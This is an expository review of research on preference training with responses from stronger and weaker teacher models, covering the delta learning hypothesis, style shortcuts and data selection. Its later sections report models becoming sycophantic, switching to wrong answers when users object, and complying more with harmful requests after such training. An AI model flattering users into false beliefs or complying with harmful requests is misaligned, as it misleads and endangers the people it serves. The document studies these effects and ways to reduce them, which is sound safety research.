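Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, which sorts examples into two groups using a flat boundary in a high-dimensional space. Each model is a direction in that space, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the true one. The cosine of this angle, $\alpha$, is 1 for a model with perfect accuracy and 0 for one that is guessing. The student has cosine $\alpha_0$, the better teacher $\alpha_w$ and the weaker teacher $\alpha_l$.

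Training raises the probability of the better teacher's labels and lowers that of the weaker teacher's. Where the teachers agree, the two effects cancel, so the student learns only from their disagreements. On average, each update moves the student along $v$, the better teacher's direction minus the weaker teacher's. Even if both teachers are poor, $v$ leans towards the truth by $\alpha_w - \alpha_l$. The rest of $v$ consists of the teachers' errors. The student improves if

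$$(\alpha_w - \alpha_l)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\, h_0 \cdot h_v$$

where $h_0$ and $h_v$ are the parts of the student's direction and of $v$ that lie at right angles to the truth. The left side is the useful signal. It shrinks as the student gets better, because there is less left to correct. The right side is large when the update pushes the student further into errors that it already makes.

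Two unrelated directions in a space of many dimensions are almost at right angles, so the right side is close to zero for teachers with random errors. In an example from Geng and colleagues, the student has 80% accuracy and the two teachers have 70% and 60%. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs would improve the student.

The proof guarantees an improvement but not a large one. If all three models in the example have unrelated errors, the best the student can reach is about 80.2%. Training also has to stop in time, because continuing along $v$ indefinitely would bring the student down to 57%, below either teacher. If the weaker teacher instead makes the same kinds of errors as the better one, only more of them, most of the errors cancel in $v$ and the student can reach about 87%. This could be a reason to pair two sizes from one model family, as Geng and colleagues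 always did, though they did not compare such pairs with pairs from different families.

The condition fails if the better teacher shares the student's errors and the weaker one makes different errors. Preferring the better teacher's labels then reinforces the student's mistakes. If the weaker teacher shares the student's errors, the right side becomes negative and training corrects those errors. This agrees with Pan and colleagues' finding that a few rejected responses from the student can help a great deal. Language models learn from much of the same text, so their errors are probably more related than the random directions in the proof.

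### Where size labels fall short

The original experiments used students of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Besides Tülu-3-8B-SFT, Geng and colleagues trained OLMo-2-7B-SFT. Its average score rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with the Qwen pairs and to 54.8 with its developers' own preference data. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) extends the result to reasoning models, for which 7B-over-3B pairs worked about as well as correct and incorrect solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1.

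Across the three datasets from small models, the average score ranged from 59.3 to 63.4, while the AlpacaEval 2 result varied much more, from 15.8 to 36.1. AlpacaEval 2 alone accounts for 1.8 of the 4.1 points between the best and worst averages. Whether a weak teacher is good enough therefore depends heavily on the benchmark.

In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) got much worse results with students of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They took the preference data for OLMo2-1B-SFT, in which a judge had ranked responses from many models, and replaced the responses with pairs from two sizes of one model family, labelled by model size. The original data raised the student's average over four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the replacements lowered it by an average of 0.14 points across several pairs of models. Six other students also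 gained less from the size-labelled pairs than from the original data, and about half of them got worse.

The results conflict even on the same benchmarks. The Qwen pairs raised OLMo-2-7B-SFT by 7.1 points on GSM8K and 5.0 on IFEval, while the replacement pairs changed OLMo2-1B-SFT by +0.5 and −0.3 on those tests. But Curci and colleagues did not try the Qwen 2.5 pair that had worked best, and some of their pairs, such as Gemma 2 27B over 9B, used two much stronger models. Such pairs should work poorly if the conjecture about the 72-billion-parameter model is right.

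Curci and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that the student learns to recognise the writer instead of the better answer. Take any feature of style, such as a bulleted list, which appears in a share $p_w$ of the larger model's responses and $p_l$ of the smaller one's. Someone who sees only this feature can pick out the chosen response with accuracy

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_w - p_l|$$

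If the larger model uses lists 70% of the time and the smaller one 30%, lists alone predict the preferred response in 70% of pairs. Adding prompts doesn't help, because the same two models write every pair. When many models write the responses and a judge picks between them, the model that uses more lists wins some pairs and loses others, so lists predict the preferred response less well.

In some pairs, the two responses were very easy to tell apart. Qwen3-4B wrote the longer response in 82% of its pairs with Qwen3-0.6B, while the chosen response was longer in 55% of the original pairs. The OLMo 2 pairs differed little in length, but a classifier given only formatting could still separate the responses to GSM8K problems. It scored 83% for one pair of OLMo 2 models and 100% for another pair of models, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. During DPO, students also learned to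 order size-labelled pairs far more accurately than the original ones, but they did no better on the benchmarks.

This is good evidence that the shortcut exists, but weaker evidence that it causes the poor results, because Curci and colleagues did not remove the stylistic differences and retrain. Length may partly explain why Geng and colleagues did better. Their chosen responses were shorter than the rejected ones, probably in part because the smallest models sometimes repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. Curci and colleagues discarded responses that hit the limit, which would have removed such cases.

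An indirect test increased the number of writers to nine without adding a judge. The nine models were sorted into three tiers by benchmark results, and the response from the higher-tier model became the chosen one. The gain rose from 0.55 points with the average single pair to 1.45 for Qwen2-1.5B, and from 0.82 to 2.00 for Gemma-2-2B. A third student improved slightly, and Mistral-7B did not improve. All four students remained well below what they reached with the judge-ranked data.

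When Sun and colleagues trained a student on a mixture of their datasets, it did worse than with the best single pair. Training a separate set of weight changes on each dataset and then merging them worked better, with average gains of 6.8 points on reasoning and 7.3 on search. Developers can also use size-labelled pairs alongside judge-ranked ones, as the Olmo 3 team did.

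## Strong teachers in recent open training recipes

Pairing two small models was meant to make a strong teacher unnecessary. Olmo 3, a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI released in late 2025, uses the same method but with a much stronger teacher.

### Olmo 3's reasoning models

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning model that generates a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. For its preference data, Qwen3-32B generated the chosen responses to about 200,000 prompts and Qwen3-0.6B generated the rejected ones, both with their reasoning included. Earlier releases had used a judge and a varied pool of models, but too few open models made their reasoning available to fill such a pool.

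They tested the data on a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives the ten-benchmark average and four of the individual results. AIME is a high-school mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| Model | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (chosen) | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 88.8 | 87.4 |
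| Qwen3-0.6B (rejected) | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 55.8 | 62.3 |
| Student before preference training | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 76.1 | 79.7 |
| Student fine-tuned on chosen responses | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 72.6 | 76.0 |
| Student after DPO | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.5 | 75.2 |

Fine-tuning the student on the chosen responses lowered every score, even though the model that wrote them scored 12.9 points higher than the student on average. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that the student had already learned from better examples. Its fine-tuning data contained about 2.3 million examples, with reasoning from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Alternatively, any further fine-tuning might have disturbed a carefully tuned model.

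DPO on the same responses helped with mathematics and code but lowered the instruction-following score by 4.5 points. Scores from repeated evaluations of one model on IFEval have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, so the drop is probably real. In the released 7-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning more than made up for a similar loss.

DPO also left the model better prepared for reinforcement learning. In a single run, reinforcement learning alone raised the average on the ten benchmarks from 70.1 to 71.9, while DPO followed by reinforcement learning raised it to 74.1. The DPO-trained model solved more AIME problems even with up to 32 attempts at each. Ni and colleagues found that preference training hardly improved the best of 64 responses, but they used a much easier test on which the student had little room to improve.

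The experiment shows that the student needed the contrast with bad responses, but it included no run with chosen responses from a weaker model, so it doesn't show that they had to come from a 32-billion-parameter model.

### Adding judged pairs for the chat model

For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without visible reasoning, Ettinger and colleagues again used pairs from the two Qwen3 models and added about as many judge-ranked pairs. Their first judge-ranked pairs, which used an updated pool of models, didn't help. They then built pairs with a large quality gap, and report that the two kinds of data complemented each other. This fits the finding by Geng and colleagues that responses from two strong models of similar quality make a poor pair.

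To counter length bias, Ettinger and colleagues limited the difference in length between chosen and rejected responses in the chat data to 100 tokens. The same limit would remove more than half of the size-labelled pairs that Curci and colleagues made with the same two Qwen3 models, with reasoning turned off. In those pairs, the chosen response was longer by a median of 524 characters, or about 130 tokens. In their judge-ranked data, the median difference was 64 characters.

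Over the whole preference stage, the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model rose from 21.8% to 43.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 65.1% to 79.6% on MATH, but fell from 20.0% to 18.8% on LiveCodeBench. These figures don't separate the effect of the strong teacher from that of the judged pairs. Such data can also pass on unwanted traits, and *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that it can pass on a tendency to agree with the user.

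### Scaling up the chosen model

*Decomposing the Delta* (April 2026) contains the missing test of teacher strength. The student, Nvidia's reasoning model Nemotron-8B, was trained on 16,500 mathematics problems. The rejected responses always came from s1-3B, a small reasoning model, while the chosen ones came from six models of increasing ability. The researchers also had gpt-oss-120b rate the responses from 1 to 5 on five aspects of reasoning, including step coherence (whether each step follows from the one before).

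The table shows how well each source of chosen responses performs by itself and the average difference in step coherence between its responses and those of s1-3B. TheoremQA has questions from mathematics, physics and engineering.

| Source of chosen responses | MATH | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | Gap in step coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1-7B | 80.0% | 18.5% | 51.4% | 0.96 |
| s1-14B | 88.4% | 34.8% | 58.6% | 1.60 |
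| Nemotron-4B | 93.3% | 56.5% | 55.9% | 1.77 |
| Nemotron-8B (the student) | 91.2% | 61.0% | 55.6% | 2.01 |
| s1-32B | 92.6% | 55.0% | 65.9% | 2.00 |
| Nemotron-49B | 94.2% | 60.4% | 63.2% | 2.08 |

Taking chosen responses from stronger teachers made little difference to the student's results in mathematics but steadily improved its results in science and code. The researchers think the student was already very good at mathematics and had little left to gain. The table supports this, since none of the teachers beats the student on AIME. Outside mathematics, the larger teachers are clearly better than the student. For example, Nemotron-49B scores 27.7% on LiveCodeBench, compared with the student's 12.1%.

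It is less clear how training on mathematics problems improved the student at science and code. The researchers credit the gap in reasoning quality, which widened on all five measures as the chosen model improved. But most of that widening happened while the chosen responses were still worse than the student's own. Replacing Nemotron-8B with Nemotron-49B widened the gap in step coherence by only 0.07, so the gap can't explain much of any further improvement.

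A second experiment tested whether the improvement depends on correct final answers. Nemotron-4B wrote all the responses to 3,500 problems, and the researchers paired them in four combinations of correct and incorrect answers. Training the student to prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one gave the best result, raising its accuracy in mathematics from about 71.1% to 73.0%. The other three combinations raised it to at least 71.9%, even when the student was trained to prefer an incorrect answer to a correct one.

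The researchers conclude that the student learns mostly from the quality of the reasoning. But correct answers presumably have better reasoning on average, so if they are right, training on pairs with reversed labels should have made the student worse. The small gains under every condition could also come from the training setup, because the learning rate was very low and the researchers kept the best checkpoint from each run.

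Selecting pairs by reasoning quality reduced the amount of data needed. When s1-32B wrote the chosen responses, training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gap on any one measure of reasoning quality gave about the same accuracy on hard mathematics as training on all 16,500. Step coherence was the most reliable measure to select by.

### The same teacher with different rejected responses

In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) kept the teacher's answers fixed and varied the rejected responses. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 students of 7 to 72 billion parameters on GPT-4o's solutions to 75,752 programming problems. They then trained each student with DPO on another 24,248 problems, using a GPT-4o solution as the chosen response. Every chosen solution passed its unit tests, and every rejected one failed at least one.

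The rejected solutions came from a smaller model, from the original model of the student's size, or from the fine-tuned student. The table shows accuracy on 5,000 new problems, averaged over four sampled solutions per problem.

| Training | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned student, before DPO | 55.6% | 60.2% | 62.9% | 65.2% |
| More fine-tuning on the chosen solutions | 56.3% | 60.9% | 64.5% | 65.0% |
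| DPO, failures of smaller Qwen models | 57.4–58.5% | 61.6–62.6% | 64.7–65.5% | 66.7–67.5% |
| DPO, failures of the original same-size model | 54.6% | 59.6% | 63.9% | 65.9% |
| DPO, failures of the fine-tuned student | 52.7% | 58.2% | 63.1% | 65.1% |

All 18 combinations with a smaller model beat both kinds of same-size failure. Some of the differences are under a point, close to the sampling error of one result, but 18 out of 18 is unlikely to be chance. Cai and colleagues also estimate that generating rejected responses with the smaller models took between 0.9% and 50.1% of the compute needed with the original model of the student's size.

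To vary the source more gradually, Cai and colleagues mixed failures from Llama-3.2-1B with failures from the original 14-billion-parameter model. As the small model's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points, the 14-billion-parameter student's accuracy rose from 59.73% to 61.58%, 62.04%, 62.67% and 63.28%, with about half of the gain coming from the first step.

The student mostly became more reliable at problems it could already solve sometimes. Over the same range, the share of problems it solved in at least one of four attempts rose only from 72.4% to 73.2%. When the fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter student learned from its own failures, that share was 73.7%, as good as with most of the smaller models, but its average accuracy was several points lower.

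The results in mathematics are weaker. For the 14-billion-parameter student, using failures from a 3-billion-parameter model gave 83.2% on 500 MATH problems, compared with 81.3% using failures from the original same-size model. For the 72-billion-parameter student, failures from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gave better results than failures from the same-size model, but failures from the other three smaller Qwen models gave slightly worse results.

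### Why a student's own failures can be poor rejected responses

Cai and colleagues give an example in which the correct program returns the largest number in a list. A near miss might return the largest number or zero, whichever is greater. Lowering the probability of that program also discourages the search for the largest number, which is correct. A program that returns the smallest number makes a clearer contrast.

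They generalise this with a linear approximation of DPO, which compares the rejected responses from one source with those from a baseline source. Let $a$ be the total amount by which the change of source moves training towards or away from better performance, and $c$ the share of that movement in the wrong direction. The net effect early in training is then proportional to

$$a\,(1-2c)$$

If 30% of the movement goes the wrong way, the net benefit is only 40% of the total. Nobody can measure $a$ and $c$ directly, so Cai and colleagues tested the idea by altering the rejected responses.

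They first replaced the rejected responses with gibberish of the same length. At three of the four student sizes, this did hardly better than more fine-tuning on the chosen solutions. They then took real failures from a smaller model and assigned them to the wrong problems. For the 14-billion-parameter student, accuracy was 60.9% with gibberish, 61.7% with real code whose words were in random order, 62.0% with failures from other problems and 62.6% with failures on the right problems.

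More than half of the benefit in this case therefore did not come from mistakes on the particular problem. The student may have learned to avoid some general features of the smaller model's code. Curci and colleagues warn that a student can learn to recognise which model wrote an answer instead of which answer is better, but here that apparently helped somewhat.

How likely the student is to write the rejected response also seems to matter. The fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter student gave its own failures an average probability of about 92% per token, and those of the half-billion-parameter model about 68%. To test this separately from model size, Cai and colleagues drew eight failures per problem from one model and picked either a likely or an unlikely one, matching the two on length and share of tests passed. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the source, unlikely failures gave 63.1%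 and likely ones 61.9%. The difference was in the same direction for the other smaller models.

This is compatible with Xiao and colleagues' finding that using the lowest-scoring of several hundred samples as the rejected response is harmful, since such a sample may be closer to gibberish than to a typical failure of a small model. It is harder to reconcile with the work of Pan and colleagues, whose results improved when they included a few of the student's own responses in the data. But they used the student's best response out of eight, on only a tenth of the prompts, and mostly as the rejected response paired with an even better one.

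### When the student catches up with the teacher

A fixed set of teacher responses becomes less useful as the student improves. Tsai and colleagues tracked this over three rounds of Direct Nash Optimization, in which GPT-4o's single response to each prompt was compared with five new ones from the student. GPT-4o scored the responses from 0 to 6. In the first round, Llama 3.1 8B's responses averaged 3.28 and GPT-4o's averaged 4.86. The two were level in the second round, and Llama was ahead by 0.26 points in the third. Mistral 7B also improved, from 3.48 to 4.13, but stayed below GPT-4o's 4.66.

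The comparison isn't exact, because each round used different prompts and GPT-4o rated all six responses side by side. The average rating of GPT-4o's own responses fell to 4.26 by the third round of the Llama run, although it had written them all in advance. On AlpacaEval's separate set of prompts, the Llama student nearly tied with GPT-4o after the third round, winning 388 comparisons and losing 416.

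Removing GPT-4o's responses from the pool lowered the length-controlled win rate from 43.9% to 37.0%. Keeping them but always marking them as chosen lowered it slightly further, to 35.2%. The teacher's responses therefore helped as additional candidates, but not as automatic winners. The raw win rate was about 41% to 42% in all three cases, so the result depends on the correction for length. The full method's answers were also unusually long. GPT-4o was the judge, which may have exaggerated the benefit of learning from its responses.

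### Correct answers that the student would rarely write

A teacher's correct answer can still be of little use to a particular student. In *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026) reused answers that teachers had produced during their own reinforcement learning. The teachers, Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, had attempted each mathematics problem 16 times, and a program had marked every attempt right or wrong. Five students from several model families then learned from these answers, either by fine-tuning on correct ones or by DPO on correct and incorrect pairs.

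For most students, DPO did as well as fine-tuning or better. It failed for Gemma-2-2B, which had assigned the correct answers the lowest probability before training. With the larger teacher, DPO also did worse than fine-tuning for LFM2.5-1.2B, which had also assigned the answers a low probability.

The DPO loss may explain this. A pair loses weight as the log-ratios of its two responses separate, even if the correct answer is still unlikely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value used here, almost all of the weight is gone once the log-ratios differ by 50 nats. Suppose that the whole change goes into making a 500-token correct answer more likely. A student that began with an average probability of 74% per token ends at 82%. One that began at 22% ends at only 25%, and would still almost never write the answer. Fine-tuning, by contrast, keeps raising the answer's probability for as long as the answer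 is unlikely.

Fine-tuning on easy problems before DPO raised Gemma's accuracy on the 500 MATH problems from 4.3% to 17.1%. For the students that already assigned high probability to the teacher's answers, it changed accuracy by at most three points. These results come from five students with one training run per setting, and Gemma may differ from the others in more than the probability it assigned to the answers.

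Tiwari and colleagues also found that when a problem had several correct answers, fine-tuning on the one with the highest probability under the teacher beat a random choice by about 1.5 points. Using the student's probabilities instead added roughly another point, but required scoring every answer again for each student. For DPO, they also picked incorrect answers with high probability, the opposite of what Cai and colleagues recommend. Their selection beat random pairs by 1.7 points, but it changed both responses in each pair, so the gain may have come entirely from the correct ones.

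### When a stronger teacher pays

Fine-tuning benefits more directly from a strong teacher than DPO does. In *Decomposing the Delta*, fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's answers improved the student and fine-tuning on s1-7B's answers made it worse, while DPO on pairs from either source gave similar gains. In the programming experiments, the initial fine-tuning on GPT-4o's solutions raised the 7B student from 47.9% to 55.6% and the largest student from 59.8% to 65.2%. Fine-tuning on a second set of GPT-4o solutions added at most 1.6 points. DPO using failed solutions from the best smaller model scored 1.0 to 2.5 points higher than this second round of fine-tuning.

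A developer with access to a strong teacher should therefore probably start by fine-tuning the student on the teacher's responses, for skills that the student lacks. Once this stops helping, the teacher's responses can still be useful as chosen responses, provided the student assigns them reasonably high probability. The rejected responses can come from a much weaker model. When the student's own responses are about as good as the teacher's, the best of several student samples will often be better than a single teacher response, so there is little reason to pay for the teacher.

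This advice is on firmer ground for mathematics and code than for chat. A program that checks the final answer removes most of the scoring noise that affects reward models and judges in open-ended chat. It also changes what happens as the sample budget grows. Suppose that a share $p$ of a model's responses to a problem are correct, a share $q$ are wrong but pass the check anyway, and the developer picks at random among those that pass. The chance that the chosen response is wrong is

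$$\frac{q}{p+q}$$

The share of chosen responses that are wrong does not depend on n. With $p$ at 20% and $q$ at 1%, it is about 5% whether the developer draws 5 samples or 400. A larger n only raises the chance that at least one response passes, from 69% at n = 5 to 98% at n = 16. With a reward model, by contrast, the error in the winning score keeps growing as n increases.

Larger samples can still add more mistakes to the dataset as a whole, because they bring in harder problems on which few responses pass. If 1% of the responses to such a problem are correct and another 1% are wrong but pass by accident, half of the chosen responses will be wrong.

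## When a stronger teacher makes a model less safe

Preference pairs that improve a model's mathematics or code may do little for its safety. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on pairs from different sources. The source hardly affected average scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning. But models trained to prefer GPT-4o's answers over their own complied with harmful requests nearly four times as often as models trained only on their own answers.

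### Where the pairs came from

The students were two versions each of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned them on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. They then built seven preference datasets from the same 10,000 safety-related prompts and used these datasets to train the students with DPO.

For one dataset, the student wrote several responses to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst. In three others, the student wrote the rejected response, and the chosen one came from GPT-4o, a larger open model, or the human-preferred responses in an existing dataset. No scorer checked that these chosen responses were better than the student's. For two more datasets, a reward model picked the best and worst responses from a pool of models. The smaller pool held the six students, and the larger one added GPT-4o and four larger open models. The last dataset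 kept the original human-labelled pairs.

The safety test used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set. GPT-4o scored the trained models' answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table shows the attack success rate, which is the share of answers that scored 5.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average of six students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
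| GPT-4o's | Student's | 56% | 52% | 66% | 54% |
| Larger open model's | Student's | 50% | 62% | 68% | 55% |
| Preferred by annotators | Student's | 64% | 56% | 68% | 57% |
| Best of 6 models | Worst of 6 models | 26% | 17% | 40% | 28% |
| Best of 11 models | Worst of 11 models | 30% | 5% | 39% | 22% |
| Preferred by annotators | Rejected by annotators | 27% | 25% | 41% | 26% |
| Student's best | Student's worst | 16% | 3% | 29% | 14% |

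With 100 requests, each rate has a standard error of up to 5 points. The gap between the first three rows and the rest is much larger than that and appears for all six students. The students' own responses also gave the lowest rate for every student, and repeating the test with harmful prompts from an Anthropic dataset led to the same conclusion.

The teacher's strength doesn't seem to cause the drop in safety. The responses that annotators preferred came from Alpaca models, which are much weaker than GPT-4o, but they did just as badly as GPT-4o's when paired with the student's own responses. That pairing gave an attack success rate of 57%, compared with 26% when the same preferred responses were paired with the ones annotators had rejected.

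It is less certain that the student's own responses are better than a ranked pool. Wang and colleagues also used a cruder measure, which counts an attack as successful unless the answer contains a standard refusal phrase. By that measure, the average attack success rate was 36% with the pool of 11 models and 54% with the student's own responses. But the phrase list misses many refusals. One Mistral model had a success rate of 89% by this measure and 3% when GPT-4o judged the answers. The three datasets that used the student's responses as the rejected ones without checking them did worst on both measures.

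The results table doesn't include the students before DPO, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o's responses made them less safe or only failed to make them safer.

The finding that general ability stayed the same is also limited, because it comes from separate training runs on UltraFeedback prompts. Wang and colleagues did not test the less safe models for general ability. Averages over five benchmarks differed by at most 2 points between response sources, but scores on individual benchmarks differed more. TruthfulQA scores were 4 to 11 points higher when the chosen responses came from GPT-4o than when they came from the student's own ranked responses. None of the five benchmarks uses a judge to compare whole written answers, the kind of test on which other experiments found the largest effects from improving the chosen responses.

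### Learning to recognise the writer

When one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, style alone can predict the label, as Curci and colleagues found with some size-labelled pairs. The student can lower the DPO loss by making the teacher's style more likely and its own less likely, without learning anything about harm.

The shortcut also uses up the training signal. Suppose both responses are 250 tokens long and a change of style makes every token 10% more likely in the chosen response and 10% less likely in the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value used here, this removes almost all of the pair's weight, so the pair has little further influence on what the student learns.

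The training curves fit this account. The loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o's responses were the chosen ones, but it fell slowly with the student's own pairs. Wang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. It scored nearly all chosen responses close to 1 and nearly all rejected ones close to 0 on the GPT-4o pairs, while the scores of the two groups overlapped much more on the student's own pairs.

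Across the students and datasets, attack success was lowest where the classifier separated the pairs moderately well. It was high where the classifier separated them almost perfectly, and it also rose where the classifier could hardly separate them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the pairs that were hard to separate differ too little in safety or have inconsistent labels.

Separability doesn't reveal which feature the student learned, however. A dataset that always preferred a refusal to a harmful answer would also be easy to classify, and the student would correctly learn to refuse. Wang and colleagues tried to remove three possible shortcuts from the pairs of annotator-preferred and student responses, which had given an attack success rate of 51%. Matching average lengths gave 49%, removing stray formatting gave 60%, and keeping only pairs in which both responses were equally relevant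 to the prompt gave 53%. None of these changes is clearly larger than the sampling error, so the shortcut remains unidentified.

Wrong labels could also explain part of the result. The students had already been through safety training and presumably refused some of the prompts. If a student refused and the other model gave a partial answer, the pair would train the student not to refuse. A developer could separate the two explanations by keeping the same two models as the sources of responses but using a reward model to label the better response. Wang and colleagues describe such a dataset, but their full table of safety results doesn't include it.

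### What selection from one model can still amplify

Best-of-n selection largely removes this shortcut when all the candidates come from the same model, because they then share much of their style. But the selection still favours whatever the scorer overrates. Shapira and colleagues apply this point to sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief.

Selection makes agreement, like any other trait, more common if it is over-represented among the highest-scoring responses. As n grows, that group becomes smaller and more extreme, so scoring above average is eventually not enough to make agreement more common.

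For example, suppose 20% of a model's responses agree with a user's mistake. In case A, agreeing responses make up 65% of the top-scoring tenth and 15% of the rest. In case B, all agreeing responses score between the 60th and 80th percentiles. The table shows the share of chosen responses that agree with the user.

| n | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 29% | 30% |
| 5 | 35% | 25% |
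| 16 | 56% | 3% |

In case A, agreement keeps growing with n. In case B, it grows at first but almost disappears at larger n, because some accurate response nearly always scores higher. A small n could still teach the model to agree in case B under the max-min rule. At n = 5, agreement appears in 25% of chosen responses but only 1% of rejected ones, and DPO learns from that contrast.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or doubts a previous answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that gave the facts. The reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers applied best-of-n to another model's responses, sycophancy rose with n on those questions and fell on the others. The overall effect of a larger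 n therefore depends on the mix of prompts.

The reward models had at most 7 billion parameters. Tone may also have affected their scores, because the model had instructions to support the user when it wrote the agreeing responses. The experiment selected responses at run time without training a policy on them.

How often the model shows the behaviour beforehand also matters. Best-of-n multiplies a response's probability by at most n, so at n = 5 a behaviour found in 1% of responses can appear in at most 5% of the chosen ones. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop reward training from increasing sycophancy. They did not test this penalty, which requires a reliable way to detect agreement.

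### Sycophancy passed from teacher to student

The choice of teachers can also make a model sycophantic, even when almost no response in the dataset is sycophantic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measures sycophancy during the training of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter chat model. After the model answered a multiple-choice question correctly, the researchers had the user object without naming another answer. The model switched to a wrong answer 12.5% of the time before DPO, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after reinforcement learning.

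Training only on the pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, about half of the data, raised the sycophancy rate to 38.1%. Training only on the judge-ranked pairs raised it to 21.1%, and fine-tuning on only the chosen responses from the whole dataset gave 21.3%. Six other preference-training methods produced about as much sycophancy as DPO, or more.

The researchers then replaced the two Qwen models with other teachers and trained a new student on each pair. The table shows how often the teachers and their students gave in.

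| Chosen model | Rejected model | Student after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (26.3%) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | 21.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |

In the first row, the student gave in almost three times as often as the model whose responses it was trained to prefer. This fits the delta learning hypothesis, because Qwen3-32B gave in about 22 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Across 15 students, the logarithm of the corresponding ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in how often the students gave in.

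The ratio can't be the whole explanation. Qwen3-14B gave in slightly less often than Qwen3-4B, yet training the student to prefer its responses doubled the rate at which the student gave in. Two Llama models with nearly equal rates also produced a large increase. In both cases the larger model was chosen, so the student may be learning some other trait of larger models that makes it give in more easily. The OLMo 2 pair is evidence against this, because the larger model was chosen there too and the student's rate stayed about the same.

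Reversing the original labels almost eliminated the behaviour, but it also cut the student's MMLU score from 57.7% to 39.3%, partly because many of its answers no longer contained a readable choice.

A developer who read the data would probably not notice the problem. Only 11 of about 260,000 pairs contained a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving in. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a user's false claim, that response was chosen only 10.6% of the time. A probe of the model's internal activity identified the 60,000 pairs most closely linked to the behaviour, but removing them did not reduce it. The effect grew steadily with the amount of data, from 14.3% with 10,000 random pairs to 31.1% with 75,000.

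Drawing responses from many models and ranking them with a judge may help. DPO on Tülu 3's judge-ranked data lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. With those responses replaced by ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, DPO raised the rate to 27.0%. In Wang and colleagues' safety results, ranked pools also did much better than pairs in which one fixed model wrote all the chosen responses and another wrote all the rejected ones.

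### How far the results carry over

GPT-4o is an old model to use as a judge by now, but its errors are unlikely to account for a 40-point difference in attack success. It was also one of the teachers, so a bias towards its own style should have led it to rate the students trained on its responses as safer, but it rated them as less safe. A larger limitation is that the students were base models from 2023 and 2024 with fairly short safety training, while developers now train models for safety at several stages.

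Experiments on newer models suggest that a teacher's text can still be a poor source of safety data. In *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning the reasoning model Qwen3-1.7B on SafeChain, a dataset of safe answers written by a larger teacher, raised its average rate of harmful responses on three tests from 47% to 50%. Fine-tuning it instead on its own answers to the same prompts, with an instruction to refuse the harmful ones and a filter to remove unsafe answers, lowered the rate to 23%. But another teacher-written dataset, STAR-1, lowered it to 31%, so the quality of the teacher's data matters as well.

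*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) compares two ways for a 1.7-billion-parameter student to learn from a safer teacher of the same size. Training on text the teacher wrote could leave the student less robust than ordinary safety training. Having the teacher guide the student on the student's own text worked better. Neither experiment used DPO, so they support using a student's own text but don't test the style shortcut.

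In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) extended the work on sycophancy in Olmo 3 to students of 13 and 32 billion parameters. They added a penalty to DPO that applies when the student's preference between two responses depends on an internal signal associated with sycophancy. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty kept sycophancy near its level before DPO and preserved most of the benchmark gains. It also worked in the two larger models. Removing 30,000 suspicious pairs helped only slightly.

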